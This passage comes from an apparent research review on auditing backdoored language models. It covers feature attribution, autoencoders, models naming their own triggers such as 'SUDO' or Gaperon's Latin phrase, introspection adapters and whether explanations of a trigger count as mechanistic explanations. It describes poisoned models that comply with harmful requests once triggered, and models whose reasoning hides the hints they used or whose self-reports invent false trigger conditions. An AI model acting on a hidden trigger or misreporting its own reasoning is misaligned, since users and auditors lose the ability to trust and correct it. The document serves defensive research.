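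This result can occur even when the attribution is accurate. Suppose French leads English by 10 logits, and one feature contributes 4 of them. Its attribution of 4 may be the largest of any feature, but removing the feature still leaves French ahead by 6. The attribution also measures a contribution to the margin at only one position, while the intervention tests which language the model writes over up to 64 tokens.

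Gradient-based estimates of a change's effect can also be inaccurate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinear behaviour in the parts of the network after the component being tested. They correct much of it by also measuring how the gradient changes along the way. Kramár and colleagues found two kinds of error that make attribution patching miss important components. These problems probably matter less at layer 31, because little follows it except the conversion into logits. A more accurate estimate might well rank the same three features as drivers.

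The driver label also isn't very selective. Across the layers of both models, it applied to 105 of the 130 features with an F1 above 0.05.

Antoun and colleagues interpret the layer-31 features as signs that the model has already chosen French. The best detector among them mostly promotes common French function words, which supports this interpretation. However, their selection rule may have excluded layer-31 features that control the language. A feature that makes the model write French would probably also be active throughout ordinary French documents, so its precision, and therefore its F1, would be too low for it to be selected. The experiment shows that these three features aren't useful for controlling the output, but it doesn't rule out that other features in layer 31 are.

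Attribution to internal features therefore has a limitation similar to a saliency map's. The scores identify features that contribute to the French output, but they don't explain how the Latin phrase caused the switch. Looking inside the network provides more components to score, but explaining the mechanism still requires interventions.

### Autoencoders that never saw the trigger

Someone auditing a suspicious model usually has no triggered text to train an autoencoder on. Antoun and colleagues approximated this situation by removing the triggers from the training text. The table compares the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model. The other rows show the main autoencoder design.

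| Triggered examples in training text | French: best steering | French: largest valid fall after removal | German: best steering | German: largest valid fall after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | Not valid in best steering run | 93% | Not valid in best steering run |
| About 0.02% | 95% | 38 points | 7% | 2 points |
| About 1% | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

Autoencoders trained without triggered text found features that could make the model write French or German. But when the researchers inserted the reconstructions from the best steering runs into the model, the trigger switched the language only 16% of the time for French and 0% for German, even before they removed any features. The reconstructions had lost most or all of the signal that connects the trigger to the language switch.

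Losing the signal would be a useful way to disable an unknown backdoor only if the model still worked normally with the reconstruction in place. Checking this would require a separate test on ordinary tasks.

At layer 26, by contrast, the best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17, but the reconstructions preserved the backdoor. Removing residual-stream features cut French output from 75% to 39% and German output from 92% to 39%. The researchers conclude that tracing how the trigger produces the behaviour still requires comparisons with triggered text. That seems right, because removing a weak detector could partly suppress the backdoor by interfering with the output language in general.

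A real audit would be harder than this experiment. The researchers trained the autoencoders without the triggers, but they used triggered prompts to calculate F1 and choose which features to test. An auditor without the trigger would have tens of thousands of features and no F1 scores to rank them by. They could add each feature to clean prompts and look for strange behaviour, but finding one that produces French would not be evidence of a backdoor, since any model that can write French must have some way of producing it.

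Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin and colleagues trained a model on the false claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They found vectors that made the model give this warning, but the features closest to those vectors had no clear connection to peanuts, so finding the vectors did not reveal the condition that normally produces the warning.

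Autoencoders that weren't trained on a particular trigger may still help detect it in use. Mahmoud and colleagues used publicly available autoencoders to train a classifier on features from one known backdoor, then tested whether it could distinguish triggered from clean prompts in models with other backdoors. Its average score was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This could give an auditor some warning without knowing the new trigger, but only after someone has supplied a prompt that contains it.

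## Models that describe their own trigger

An auditor can also ask a language model about its backdoor directly, without patching its attention heads. The model may give what seems to be an explanation, such as that the word SUDO makes it comply with harmful requests. That answer supports three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
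| The model names the trigger | It answers "SUDO" | The word matches the planted trigger, or activates the backdoor |
| The model states the rule | It writes that SUDO makes it comply with harmful requests | Its behaviour on new prompts fits the stated rule |
| The written text is part of the process | It writes about SUDO before complying | Changing or removing the text changes the response |

A model could name SUDO and state the rule correctly even if nothing it writes affects what it does.

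### Explanations written after the answer

In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) asked backdoored models to explain their own predictions. Most of their experiments used Llama 3-8B, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews or tweets. The triggers were the word "random", the sentence "Practice makes better." and a particular sentence structure. Each worked at least 95% of the time.

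To get an explanation, they gave the model a review followed by "The sentiment of the above movie review is positive because" (or "negative because") and let it finish the sentence. They collected five explanations for each of 100 clean and 100 triggered inputs. In one example, the review calls a film "unflinchingly bleak and desperate". Without a trigger, the model labelled the review negative, and the explanations cited "bleak" and "desperate". With the trigger "##" added, the model labelled it positive, and the explanations were inconsistent. One described "##" as having a neutral or positive connotation, another attributed the label to "unflinchingly", and another described the film as thought-provoking.

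GPT-4o graded the explanations from 1 to 5. For film reviews with the one-word trigger, average relevance fell from 4.48 on clean inputs to 2.01 on triggered ones, and average coherence fell from 4.06 to 1.90. Explanations of the same input also varied more when it contained the trigger. GPT-4o could tell triggered from clean inputs with 97.5% accuracy by reading the explanations, so a bad explanation can indicate a triggered input even if it never mentions the trigger.

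In about 17% of triggered cases, the explanation named the trigger, for instance by saying that "##" is a positive word. "##" is not an English word, but the backdoored classifier does treat it as a positive one, so the explanation is a fair description of the classifier.

However, the prompt already contained the label, so the model had to justify whatever label it was given. Any model would struggle to explain why a bleak review is positive, and it might well cite the oddest word. Giving a clean model the same triggered reviews and wrong labels would show how much of the poor quality, and how much of the 17%, comes from the backdoor. The model had also chosen the label before it wrote the explanation, so the explanation can't be part of the process that produced the label.

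Ge and colleagues also examined how the label forms inside the model, using a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer. They calculated

emergence score = average over the last ten layers of (layer number × top word's probability)

Clean inputs scored higher. Ge and colleagues conclude that the label appears earlier for clean inputs and only in the last few layers for triggered ones. But a lower score could also mean that the model was less certain throughout, because the score depends on both when the label appears and how probable it is. In a 32-layer model, a label with probability 1 in all ten layers scores 27.5. The score falls to 6.3 if the label has probability 1 in only the last two layers, and to 13.75 if its probability is 0.5 in all ten.

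Ge and colleagues measured how the last layer divides its attention between the input and the words the model has just written as it generates an explanation. Because triggered inputs got a smaller share, the researchers infer that the model largely ignores the review and builds on its own words. That is plausible, but a model explaining a wrong label has little in the review to cite, so the same control is needed here.

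### Naming a trigger that isn't in the prompt

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ask a model to name a trigger without showing it the trigger, which is harder than pointing to an odd word in the prompt. Their prompt explains what a backdoor is, describes the suspected effect and asks for one possible trigger. They score each guess by its overlap with the planted trigger (the Jaccard index) and keep the best of several guesses.

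Two models with ordinary backdoors scored 0. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A leads to B tends to fail when asked what leads to B. Poisoning trains a model to produce the attacker's response after the trigger, but not to produce the trigger itself. The researchers therefore added copies of the training examples with prompt and response swapped, so that the model also learned to write prompts containing the trigger. Even with 200 guesses, the scores rose to only 0.02 and 0.042.

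They then used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Each guess was tested on ten prompts, with a frozen copy of the backdoored model writing the responses:

reward = (s + s × l) / 2

Here s is the share of prompts on which the guess works, and l is a score between 0 and 1 that is higher for shorter guesses. A guess that never works scores zero, however short it is. After this training, scores on five backdoors ranged from about 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest score was for a trigger made of one character repeated ten times. The model answered with five repetitions, which also set off the backdoor, so the metric penalised a working trigger.

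This is good evidence that a model can learn to name its trigger, but weaker evidence of what Shen and colleagues call self-awareness, because the model can learn from the reward which guesses work. The training is partly a trigger search in which the model proposes the candidates. Once "SUDO" has received a high reward, the model will repeat it whether or not it has access to its own backdoor. An experimenter could check this by giving a clean model the same rewards and seeing whether it also learns to answer "SUDO".

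The backdoored model probably has an advantage, since the swapped examples trained it to write prompts containing the trigger. But this advantage comes from memorized training data, much like the leaked examples that Microsoft's scanner relies on.

The analysis the model writes before each guess doesn't explain the guess either. In an example from late in training, the model discusses a request about treating someone with schizophrenia, notes that it contains no known safety keywords, and then answers "SUDO", though nothing in the analysis leads to that word.

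### The right behaviour with the wrong condition

Other researchers train models to describe their hidden behaviour in general. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, including 100 with backdoors, such as one that adds errors only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each of these models state its behaviour. The same adapter can be attached to models that weren't used to train it.

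On 56 models trained to hide their behaviour, an auditing agent with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. But the adapter also has a high false-positive rate. A model with none of the behaviours used in training tends to report one of them anyway.

The most relevant test for backdoors used nine models that answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter's reports led to the discovery of the covert behaviour in 57.8% of runs but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher's name appeared only in users' messages, and that fine-tuning had taught the models to produce only the replies. Shen and colleagues tried to overcome the same obstacle by swapping prompts and responses.

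Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a separate adapter for each model. They first find a direction for the learned behaviour by subtracting the model's average activation on ordinary prompts from its average activation on its fine-tuning data. They then train the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers questions about itself.

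They compared the two kinds of adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. They asked 100 questions, sampled five answers to each, and counted a hit if at least one answer described the behaviour.

| | General adapter | Separate adapter for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Average hit rate | 39% | 66% |
| Answers that describe a false behaviour | 59% | 29% |

One of these models switches to French when a prompt contains the tag SYNTH between vertical bars. Kutsyk and Zieliński repeated the test on versions of this model saved during training. The hit rate was at most 8% while the trigger had little effect, and above 50% once the trigger worked well. So the reports seem to depend on what the model has learned, not just on what its training data contains.

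But these scores cover only the behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński acknowledge that reports with the correct behaviour often contain a made-up condition, for example that the model switches to French when a user greets it in Spanish. An auditor who believed this would try Spanish greetings, see nothing unusual and perhaps decide that the model was safe.

Shen and colleagues got the trigger from the model after telling it about the behaviour, while the adapters often reveal the behaviour but not the trigger. Neither result shows that a model can state the whole rule, including both the trigger and the behaviour.

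A model's description of its own trigger could match the attacker's rule and still be wrong about the model. If Gaperon reported that its exact Latin phrase makes it write French, it would be describing the rule its developers planted rather than the looser one it learned. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a suitable test for written reasoning, in which researchers change the factors the model calls decisive and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

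### Whether the written reasoning affects the answer

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so this text could be part of the process that produces the answer. Researchers often study this by putting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the model reports using it. Like a trigger, a hint changes the answer, but nobody has trained the model to respond to that particular hint.

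Models often don't acknowledge hints in their chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier results in which a Claude model acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. It also describes a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A chain of thought that never mentions a trigger is therefore poor evidence that the trigger had no effect.

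Mentioning the trigger in the reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning affects the output either. Testing that requires editing the reasoning, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do it. Removing steps tests whether the model needs its reasoning, while inserting an error tests whether the reasoning constrains what the model writes next. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports probe results showing that models often commit to an answer early in the chain, so the effect of an edit may depend on where it is made.

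For a backdoor, the experimenter could delete every sentence about SUDO from the reasoning and let the model continue. If the model still complied, it would not need those sentences, since it can attend to SUDO in the prompt. The experimenter could also insert the sentences into the reasoning for a prompt without SUDO. If the model then complied, that would show that the sentences can produce the behaviour.

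The backdoor studies described here can't support this third claim because Ge and colleagues collected explanations after the label, and in the other studies researchers asked for descriptions separately from the triggered behaviour.

### When a correct description may count as an explanation

There is still a good case for accepting an accurate self-description as an explanation. A user who learns from it that SUDO makes the model comply with harmful requests can predict when the model will misbehave and avoid those cases. A list of attention heads doesn't let the user do this. We also accept people's reasons for their actions without asking which neurons were involved.

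A model may also have information about itself that is hard to get from outside. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models trained to explain their own computations were more accurate than other models trained to explain those same computations. The explanations included predicted results of activation patching, so self-descriptions can cover more than inputs and outputs. Shenoy and colleagues also found that an adapter with very few weights, attached to one layer, achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. This suggests the model already contained much of the information and training mainly made it easier to express.

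The main objection is that a correct report can have a different cause from the behaviour it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*. The same training could install a backdoor and separately teach the model a true sentence about it. Shen and colleagues' reward could easily do this, because it teaches the model which word to say. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson found that people do something similar when they explain their choices from general beliefs about how such choices are made. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses this finding to distinguish accurate information from an accurate explanation.

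Grounding is a stricter standard. It requires that changing the internal property must change the report, as *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) explains. Lindsey (2026) includes grounding among the criteria for introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for signs of grounding in models that had learned preferences instead of backdoors. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with random preferences over five attributes such as noise and price, but never trained it to describe those preferences. An early version's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. In a later version, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

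They then built 32 pairs of models from these two versions, so that both models in a pair chose well but only one described its choices accurately. For each model, they scored how much each part of a small adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others.

Atkinson and colleagues then ranked the adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top ones, and measured the effect on the other task. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the effect. This is decent evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism, but the similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so a single model's score can't show whether its tasks share one. They suggest that an accurate reporter with low similarity might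 be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports through an unrelated mechanism.

The same question applies to a backdoored model that has learned to name SUDO. An experimenter could disable the components that the backdoor needs and ask for the trigger again. If the model still answered "SUDO" after the word had stopped triggering the backdoor, its answer would not depend on those components. If the model stopped answering "SUDO", the experimenter would have to check that it could still answer other questions about itself, because general damage could also prevent it from naming the trigger.

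## Does finding the trigger explain the model's reasoning?

Whether a trigger comes from a saliency map, a search or the model's own report, the finding is that a particular input makes the model give a particular output. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether a statement of this form explains anything, and the answer depends a lot on what someone wants explained.

### A balloon and a gas law

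In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver imagine a woman who heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Together, the law and the heat from the hair dryer explain why the balloon popped: the gas expanded as it got hotter. But the law can't explain why gases expand when heated, since it only restates that fact more precisely. Explaining that requires an account of the gas's molecules.

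The same distinction applies to a backdoored road-sign classifier. The sticker explains why the network labelled this stop sign "speed limit", but knowing that the sticker is the trigger doesn't explain why the network responds to stickers this way. The attacker's poisoned images explain how the network learned this response, and an account of its internal components would explain how it produces the wrong label now.

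### What would have happened without the trigger

*Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) gives an early version of the account that most favours counting a trigger as an explanation. On this account, we explain an event by saying what would have happened if things had been different. Heating a balloon explains why it pops, because cooler gas would have taken up less space. A falling barometer doesn't explain a storm, even though it regularly precedes one, because the storm would still come if someone kept the barometer from falling.

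A planted trigger passes this test, because an experimenter can add the sticker, leave everything else alone and watch the label change. A saliency map alone doesn't show that a highlighted region would pass, because the region, like the barometer, could be correlated with the outcome without causing it.

However, knowing the trigger lets us answer only a few what-if questions. Someone who knows Gaperon's Latin phrase can predict that deleting it will keep the text in English, but not that reversing its three words will still produce French about 70% of the time. The rule the model learned covers both cases, so finding it gives a better explanation of the same kind.

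Even on Woodward's account, knowing a model's internals adds to the explanation, because what-if questions can also be about internals, such as "What if someone deleted this attention head?" In a passage that Siegel and Craver quote, Woodward argues that simplified models of memory explain something if they capture "the dependency relations in real neural structures".

Someone could reply that once a backdoor's trigger is known, there is very little left to explain. A heat map of an ordinary photograph of a harvester doesn't show how the network combines the wheels, metal and field. By comparison, the rule "If there is a yellow square, answer tench" seems complete.

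Even when a backdoor's rule is simple, its implementation can be complicated. Gaperon's switch to French can be described in one sentence, yet the ten strongest early attention heads together account for only a fifth to a quarter of the effect. That sentence may also describe the attacker's rule rather than the one the network learned.

### When an explanation only repeats the question

Siegel and Craver compare some failed explanations to the claim that sleeping pills work because they have a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to make people sleep. "The network mislabels signs with stickers because it has a sticker backdoor" has the same defect.

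In 2006, Craver criticized what he calls phenomenal models as "complete black boxes". He and Kaplan later defined such a model as one that describes a mechanism's inputs, its outputs and whatever modulates it, but not its internal causal structure. Even a complete list of the inputs that set off a backdoor would be a phenomenal model. Kaplan and Craver hold that a model must reveal at least some details of the mechanism to explain how the behaviour comes about. They don't require every detail or hold that adding more always improves an explanation.

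Critics, including Woodward, took this position to mean that the gas law explains nothing. Siegel and Craver answer that Craver accepts Woodward's account of causes, so he also accepts that heating explains the popping. By the same logic, he can accept that a sticker explains one wrong label, but he denies that it explains why the network responds to stickers as it does.

The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear, and much of the remaining disagreement is about what "the model's reasoning" means. The phrase normally refers to the steps between a question and an answer. In that sense, finding the trigger shows what started the reasoning but not what the steps were.

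### What, why, how and where

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, includes both kinds of explanation. He adapts a scheme that David Marr published in 1982 for explaining vision and other mental abilities. Zednik links the scheme's three levels to four questions. The answers below are for Gaperon's French trigger.

| Question | Marr's level | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model do? | Computational | It continues English text in French after the Latin phrase |
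| Why does it do that? | Computational | French followed the phrase in the poisoned training passages |
| How does it do that? | Algorithmic | Attention heads combine the phrase's tokens, and later layers turn the result into French |
| Where does this happen? | Implementational | In the hardware that carries out these steps |

Interpretability researchers usually use "where" more loosely, for the layers and heads involved instead of the physical chips.

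Zednik argues that people can use heat maps to answer "what" questions and sometimes "why" questions. If the highlighted pixels form a handwritten 2, the map shows that the network output "2" because the image contains a 2. People can answer a "why" question this way only when they recognise what the pixels depict. A map of the faint distortion that Nikulins and colleagues added to brain scans would be much less informative.

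According to Zednik, a "why" answer connects the network's behaviour to a regularity in its environment, either where it learned or where people use it. With a backdoor, these two environments differ, because stickers went with the label "speed limit" in the poisoned training images but don't on the road.

"How" questions need evidence from inside the network. Zednik's example is a study by Hupkes and colleagues of networks that read arithmetic from left to right. Two strategies give the right answer to 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7):

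- Finish the inner brackets first: 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1.
- Keep a running total and flip signs as needed: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1.

Just after reading the 3, a network using the first strategy should hold the value −1, while one keeping a running total should hold 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained probes to read the intermediate values, and the results fitted the running total better. But Zednik points out that it isn't clear how to use such a probe to change what the network does.

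Zednik doesn't rank the four questions, because different people need different answers. Knowing that a skin-cancer classifier relies on pen marks is enough for a doctor, but not for an engineer who has to repair it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly separates explanations for non-specialists from those for theorists, who have to test and revise hypotheses using several methods.

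### What each explanation lets someone predict

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that knowing how a system's parts work together helps people predict its behaviour on new inputs and control it. They say this matters for safety even if most users never see the details.

The image model CLIP had a weakness that resembled a sticker backdoor, though nobody had planted it. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on the apple. Highlighting the label shows what CLIP relied on, but not why it relied on the label instead of the apple. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures and to written words, which suggested that labels with other names would also fool CLIP. Someone who had seen only the phone label might have suspected a problem with that one word.

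The record for planted backdoors is weaker. Kulumba and colleagues found that Gaperon responds to other word orders by testing those orders, not by predicting the responses from the model's attention heads. Their account of the heads fits most of the results, but it hasn't yet predicted a surprising new trigger that a later test confirmed. So far, testing more inputs has been at least as useful as explaining the mechanism for finding out how a model responds to new inputs.

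Knowing the trigger doesn't show which change to the weights would disable the backdoor. Partial knowledge of the internals may not help much either. In Gaperon, researchers removed some features that detected the trigger perfectly, and this had no effect on the switch. A defender would therefore have needed evidence of what the features caused, as well as when they were active.

The damage from removing a component is harder still to predict. Yu and colleagues ranked attention heads by how much they promoted the attacker's response, but the ranking did not predict that removing only two heads would make Qwen's ordinary answers worse. Predicting this would require knowing what else the heads do. That is partly known for Gaperon, whose trigger heads overlap with its language heads. The overlap suggests that removing them should harm ordinary text in the same language, which happened for German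 but hardly at all for French in the larger models.

So a mechanistic account can support predictions that knowing the trigger can't, but only if the account is correct and detailed enough. Kästner and Crook describe a good way to check this, which is to build a new network from the account and compare it with the original. Chris Olah and his colleagues studied how an image classifier called InceptionV1 detects curves, a task that involves more than 50,000 parameters. They concluded that early filters combine into lines and simple curves, which then combine into more complete curves. One of the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand to follow this description, and the new network's responses closely matched those of the original.

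Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, because a wrong description would probably have failed it. It is more demanding than Lamparth and Reuel's replacement of an MLP, where an automatic search adjusted the replacement to match the backdoor's behaviour. A hand-built trigger detector that also copied a model's responses to inputs that nearly match the trigger would be very good evidence that researchers understood the detection stage.

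### Testing every possible input

There are far too many possible prompts to test them all. Input tests predict responses so well that enough of them might otherwise remove the need to look inside the model.

If a defender could test every possible input, the results would reveal the learned rule and every alternative trigger, including any based on style or meaning. As long as the model stayed unchanged, the defender would know how it responds to every input.

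Its mechanism could still be unknown. The invented road-sign networks A and C already showed that a spare detector can be invisible from outside. Networks can also hide components that work against each other. Let t be the strength of a sticker, from 0 for none to 1 for a clear one, and let the margin be the speed-limit score minus the stop score:

network D: margin = −5 + 6t

network E: margin = −5 + 12t − 6t

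The two networks agree on every image, even if the sticker is faint. With a clear sticker, both have a margin of +1 and answer "speed limit". Deleting the only sticker component in D returns the margin to −5 and disables the backdoor. In E, deleting the component that contributes 12t also disables the backdoor, but a defender who instead deleted the one that contributes −6t would strengthen it, raising the margin to +7.

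A network's output is a function F(x, θ) of its input x and its weights θ. Input tests vary x while θ stays fixed. A repair changes the weights to some θ′, so the output becomes F(x, θ′). Knowing F(x, θ) for every x isn't enough to determine F(x, θ′), because different networks can compute the same function now and respond differently to the same kind of edit.

A user who never changes the model could reasonably ignore how the backdoor works, but the mechanism matters to anyone who trains the model further, because it affects whether the backdoor survives. People often retrain downloaded models for their own purposes. In one experiment, for example, Gu and colleagues retrained an American road-sign network on Swedish signs.

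### Where a mechanistic account can stop

A version of the mechanist's objection to triggers also applies to mechanistic accounts. Suppose a researcher explains a backdoor by pointing to an attention head that detects the trigger. Calling the head a "trigger detector" describes its inputs and outputs but not how it detects the trigger, so it is a phenomenal model of a smaller part. Siegel and Craver raise a similar doubt about neuroscience, where an appeal to neurons being "tuned" to some feature may be another dormitive virtue.

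The researcher could go on to examine the weights, then the individual multiplications and the transistors that perform them, but more detail isn't always better. Zednik notes that someone who knows all of a network's parameter values may still be unable to predict its behavior. Kästner and Crook argue that an explanation can be useful without describing individual parameters, because patterns that involve many parameters may be easier to understand and may recur throughout the network.

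How much detail is enough therefore depends on the purpose. A defender could stop once more detail wouldn't change the choice of repair or the damage they expect, but someone studying how training creates detectors would have to continue. This answer seems sensible, but it means that finding a trigger and finding a mechanism differ partly in degree, because both leave something unexplained and the mechanism leaves less.

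### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

A further difficulty is that one network may have many mechanistic explanations that all pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check the possibilities exhaustively. One of them computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler operations do this, including:

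(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The two formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate values. When a and b are both 1, "a OR b" in the first formula is 1, while both bracketed parts of the second are 0. Looking inside the network may not show which formula it uses.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is deleted, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit.

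They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a formula and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate values. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them affected the network's output exactly as changing the values would affect the formula's result. Both candidate formulas they tested matched perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different placements in the network.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but adding operations beyond about four didn't reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

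Any circuit that is sufficient for the behaviour counts towards these numbers, so a network with two redundant detectors will contain more than one, and a good explanation of that network would include them all. XOR also has only four basic input combinations, which gives an experimenter few chances to tell the candidates apart. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to demonstrate this.

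The different interpretations of a single circuit are harder to dismiss. If two incompatible accounts both pass a causal test, passing the test can't show that either is the network's actual algorithm. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't reliably single out one account either. Méloux and colleagues suggest using stricter tests that also cover the parts an explanation leaves out, or combining several kinds of evidence.

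This is a reason to be careful about claims to have found *the* circuit behind a backdoor. Yu and colleagues showed that their 32 heads worked much better than randomly chosen ones. That is evidence that the heads matter, but another carefully chosen set might have worked equally well.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss a more relaxed response, in which several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict and control the model. Many mechanistic accounts would remain acceptable under this standard, but so would a trigger that correctly predicts when a model will misbehave. A mechanist could still object that the trigger supports fewer predictions, but not that it fails to reveal the one true algorithm.

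### A trigger as one more learned feature

A backdoor may be part of a model's normal reasoning. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nothing in the training data necessarily separates a trigger from an ordinary feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and kept the labels, which were still correct. Adding a hat to other images then pushed the network towards "cat".

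Some triggers work even though no attacker planted them. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the image "tennis ball", and antlers make a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to predict "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that any method for detecting poisoned examples must assume something about the data or the attack.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define strength by how much the network learns from one more example:

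strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the network's average performance on examples with the feature after training on k other examples that contain it. One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps the network a lot with that breed, but one more photograph with grass makes little difference. The researchers estimated these values by training 100,000 networks on random subsets of a poisoned dataset.

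Removing the most suspicious tenth of the examples and retraining worked well. In one test, accuracy on triggered images rose from 19.9% to 85.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than two points. But in one of the eight settings, where 5% of the images contained the trigger, the assumption failed at first. The networks had already learned the backdoor so thoroughly that further examples added nothing, so its measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller parts of the data solved the problem. Strength therefore measures how quickly a network is still learning a feature, which can differ from how much the finished network relies on it.

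Hughes and colleagues make a similar argument about language models. If a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", a model answers in Spanish. They ask whether this is a backdoor and answer, "Mechanistically, it sort of is!", but they don't worry about it because it isn't malicious. They think a model contains an almost unlimited number of such conditional behaviours.

A trigger is comparable to an instruction in its inputs and outputs. Gaperon's Latin phrase and a request to write in French can both change the language of the next sentence. But unlike an ordinary instruction, a planted phrase may not have many paraphrases with the same effect, and a user who writes it may not want the result.

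The remark doesn't settle whether the two work alike inside a model, which is an empirical question. Lasnier and colleagues compared Gaperon's trigger with ordinary French text, not with an instruction to write French. Repeating their patching experiment with such instructions would test this directly. The answer may differ between stages, since a trigger could have its own detector but share with instructions the components that produce the output.

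Calling a backdoor an "override" also requires evidence from inside the model. The backdoor that Zeng and colleagues traced silenced a feature for the correct label, which looks like an override. But it also activated a feature for the attacker's label, which looks more like ordinary classification with an extra piece of evidence.

People often accept "because of the ears" as an explanation of why a network labelled an image "cat". If a trigger is just another learned feature, they have little reason to reject "because of the sticker" when the trigger is a sticker. Anyone who finds the sticker explanation inadequate should probably find the ears explanation inadequate too.

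### When a cause is also a reason

"Reasoning" suggests that a model has reasons, but a cause of its output need not be a reason. If an experimenter copies a detector's activation into a run without a trigger, the copied activation causes the network to answer "speed limit". It would be odd to call that activation the network's reason, because nothing in the image led to the answer.

Zednik uses the word "reason" for a feature of the world that a network's output tracks. He retells a story, probably untrue, about a network trained to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under clouds, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Zednik concludes that its reasons had nothing to do with tanks. By this standard, a sticker can be a network's reason for answering "speed limit", and an input test can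 identify it.

A reason can also be something that justifies an answer. A sticker doesn't turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign, so it can't justify that label. But justification depends on the setting. In Nikulins and colleagues' experiment, most of the moles with pen marks in the dataset were harmless, so ink was a poor reason to diagnose cancer. In a clinic where doctors marked only the moles they had found to be cancerous, the same ink would be strong evidence of cancer, though the network could process it in the same way.

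Whether the switch to French is reasonable also depends on the standard used to judge it. Gaperon learned to predict the next token of its training text, and in that text the Latin phrase was a very good sign that French would follow. The switch is well justified as a prediction about the poisoned data, and seems unreasonable only to a reader who wanted the English to continue.

A more demanding idea of reasoning requires a model to weigh a consideration against others. An experimenter could test for this by keeping the trigger the same while strengthening the evidence against the attacker's answer, for example by putting the same sticker on blurred, ordinary and very clear stop signs. If the sticker adds a fixed amount to the speed-limit score, the network should still classify a clear enough stop sign correctly. That network treats the sticker as evidence, though bad evidence, and it would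 be fair to call that a reason. If the sticker instead wipes out the stop score, the network should misclassify even the clearest sign, and the sticker works more like a switch.
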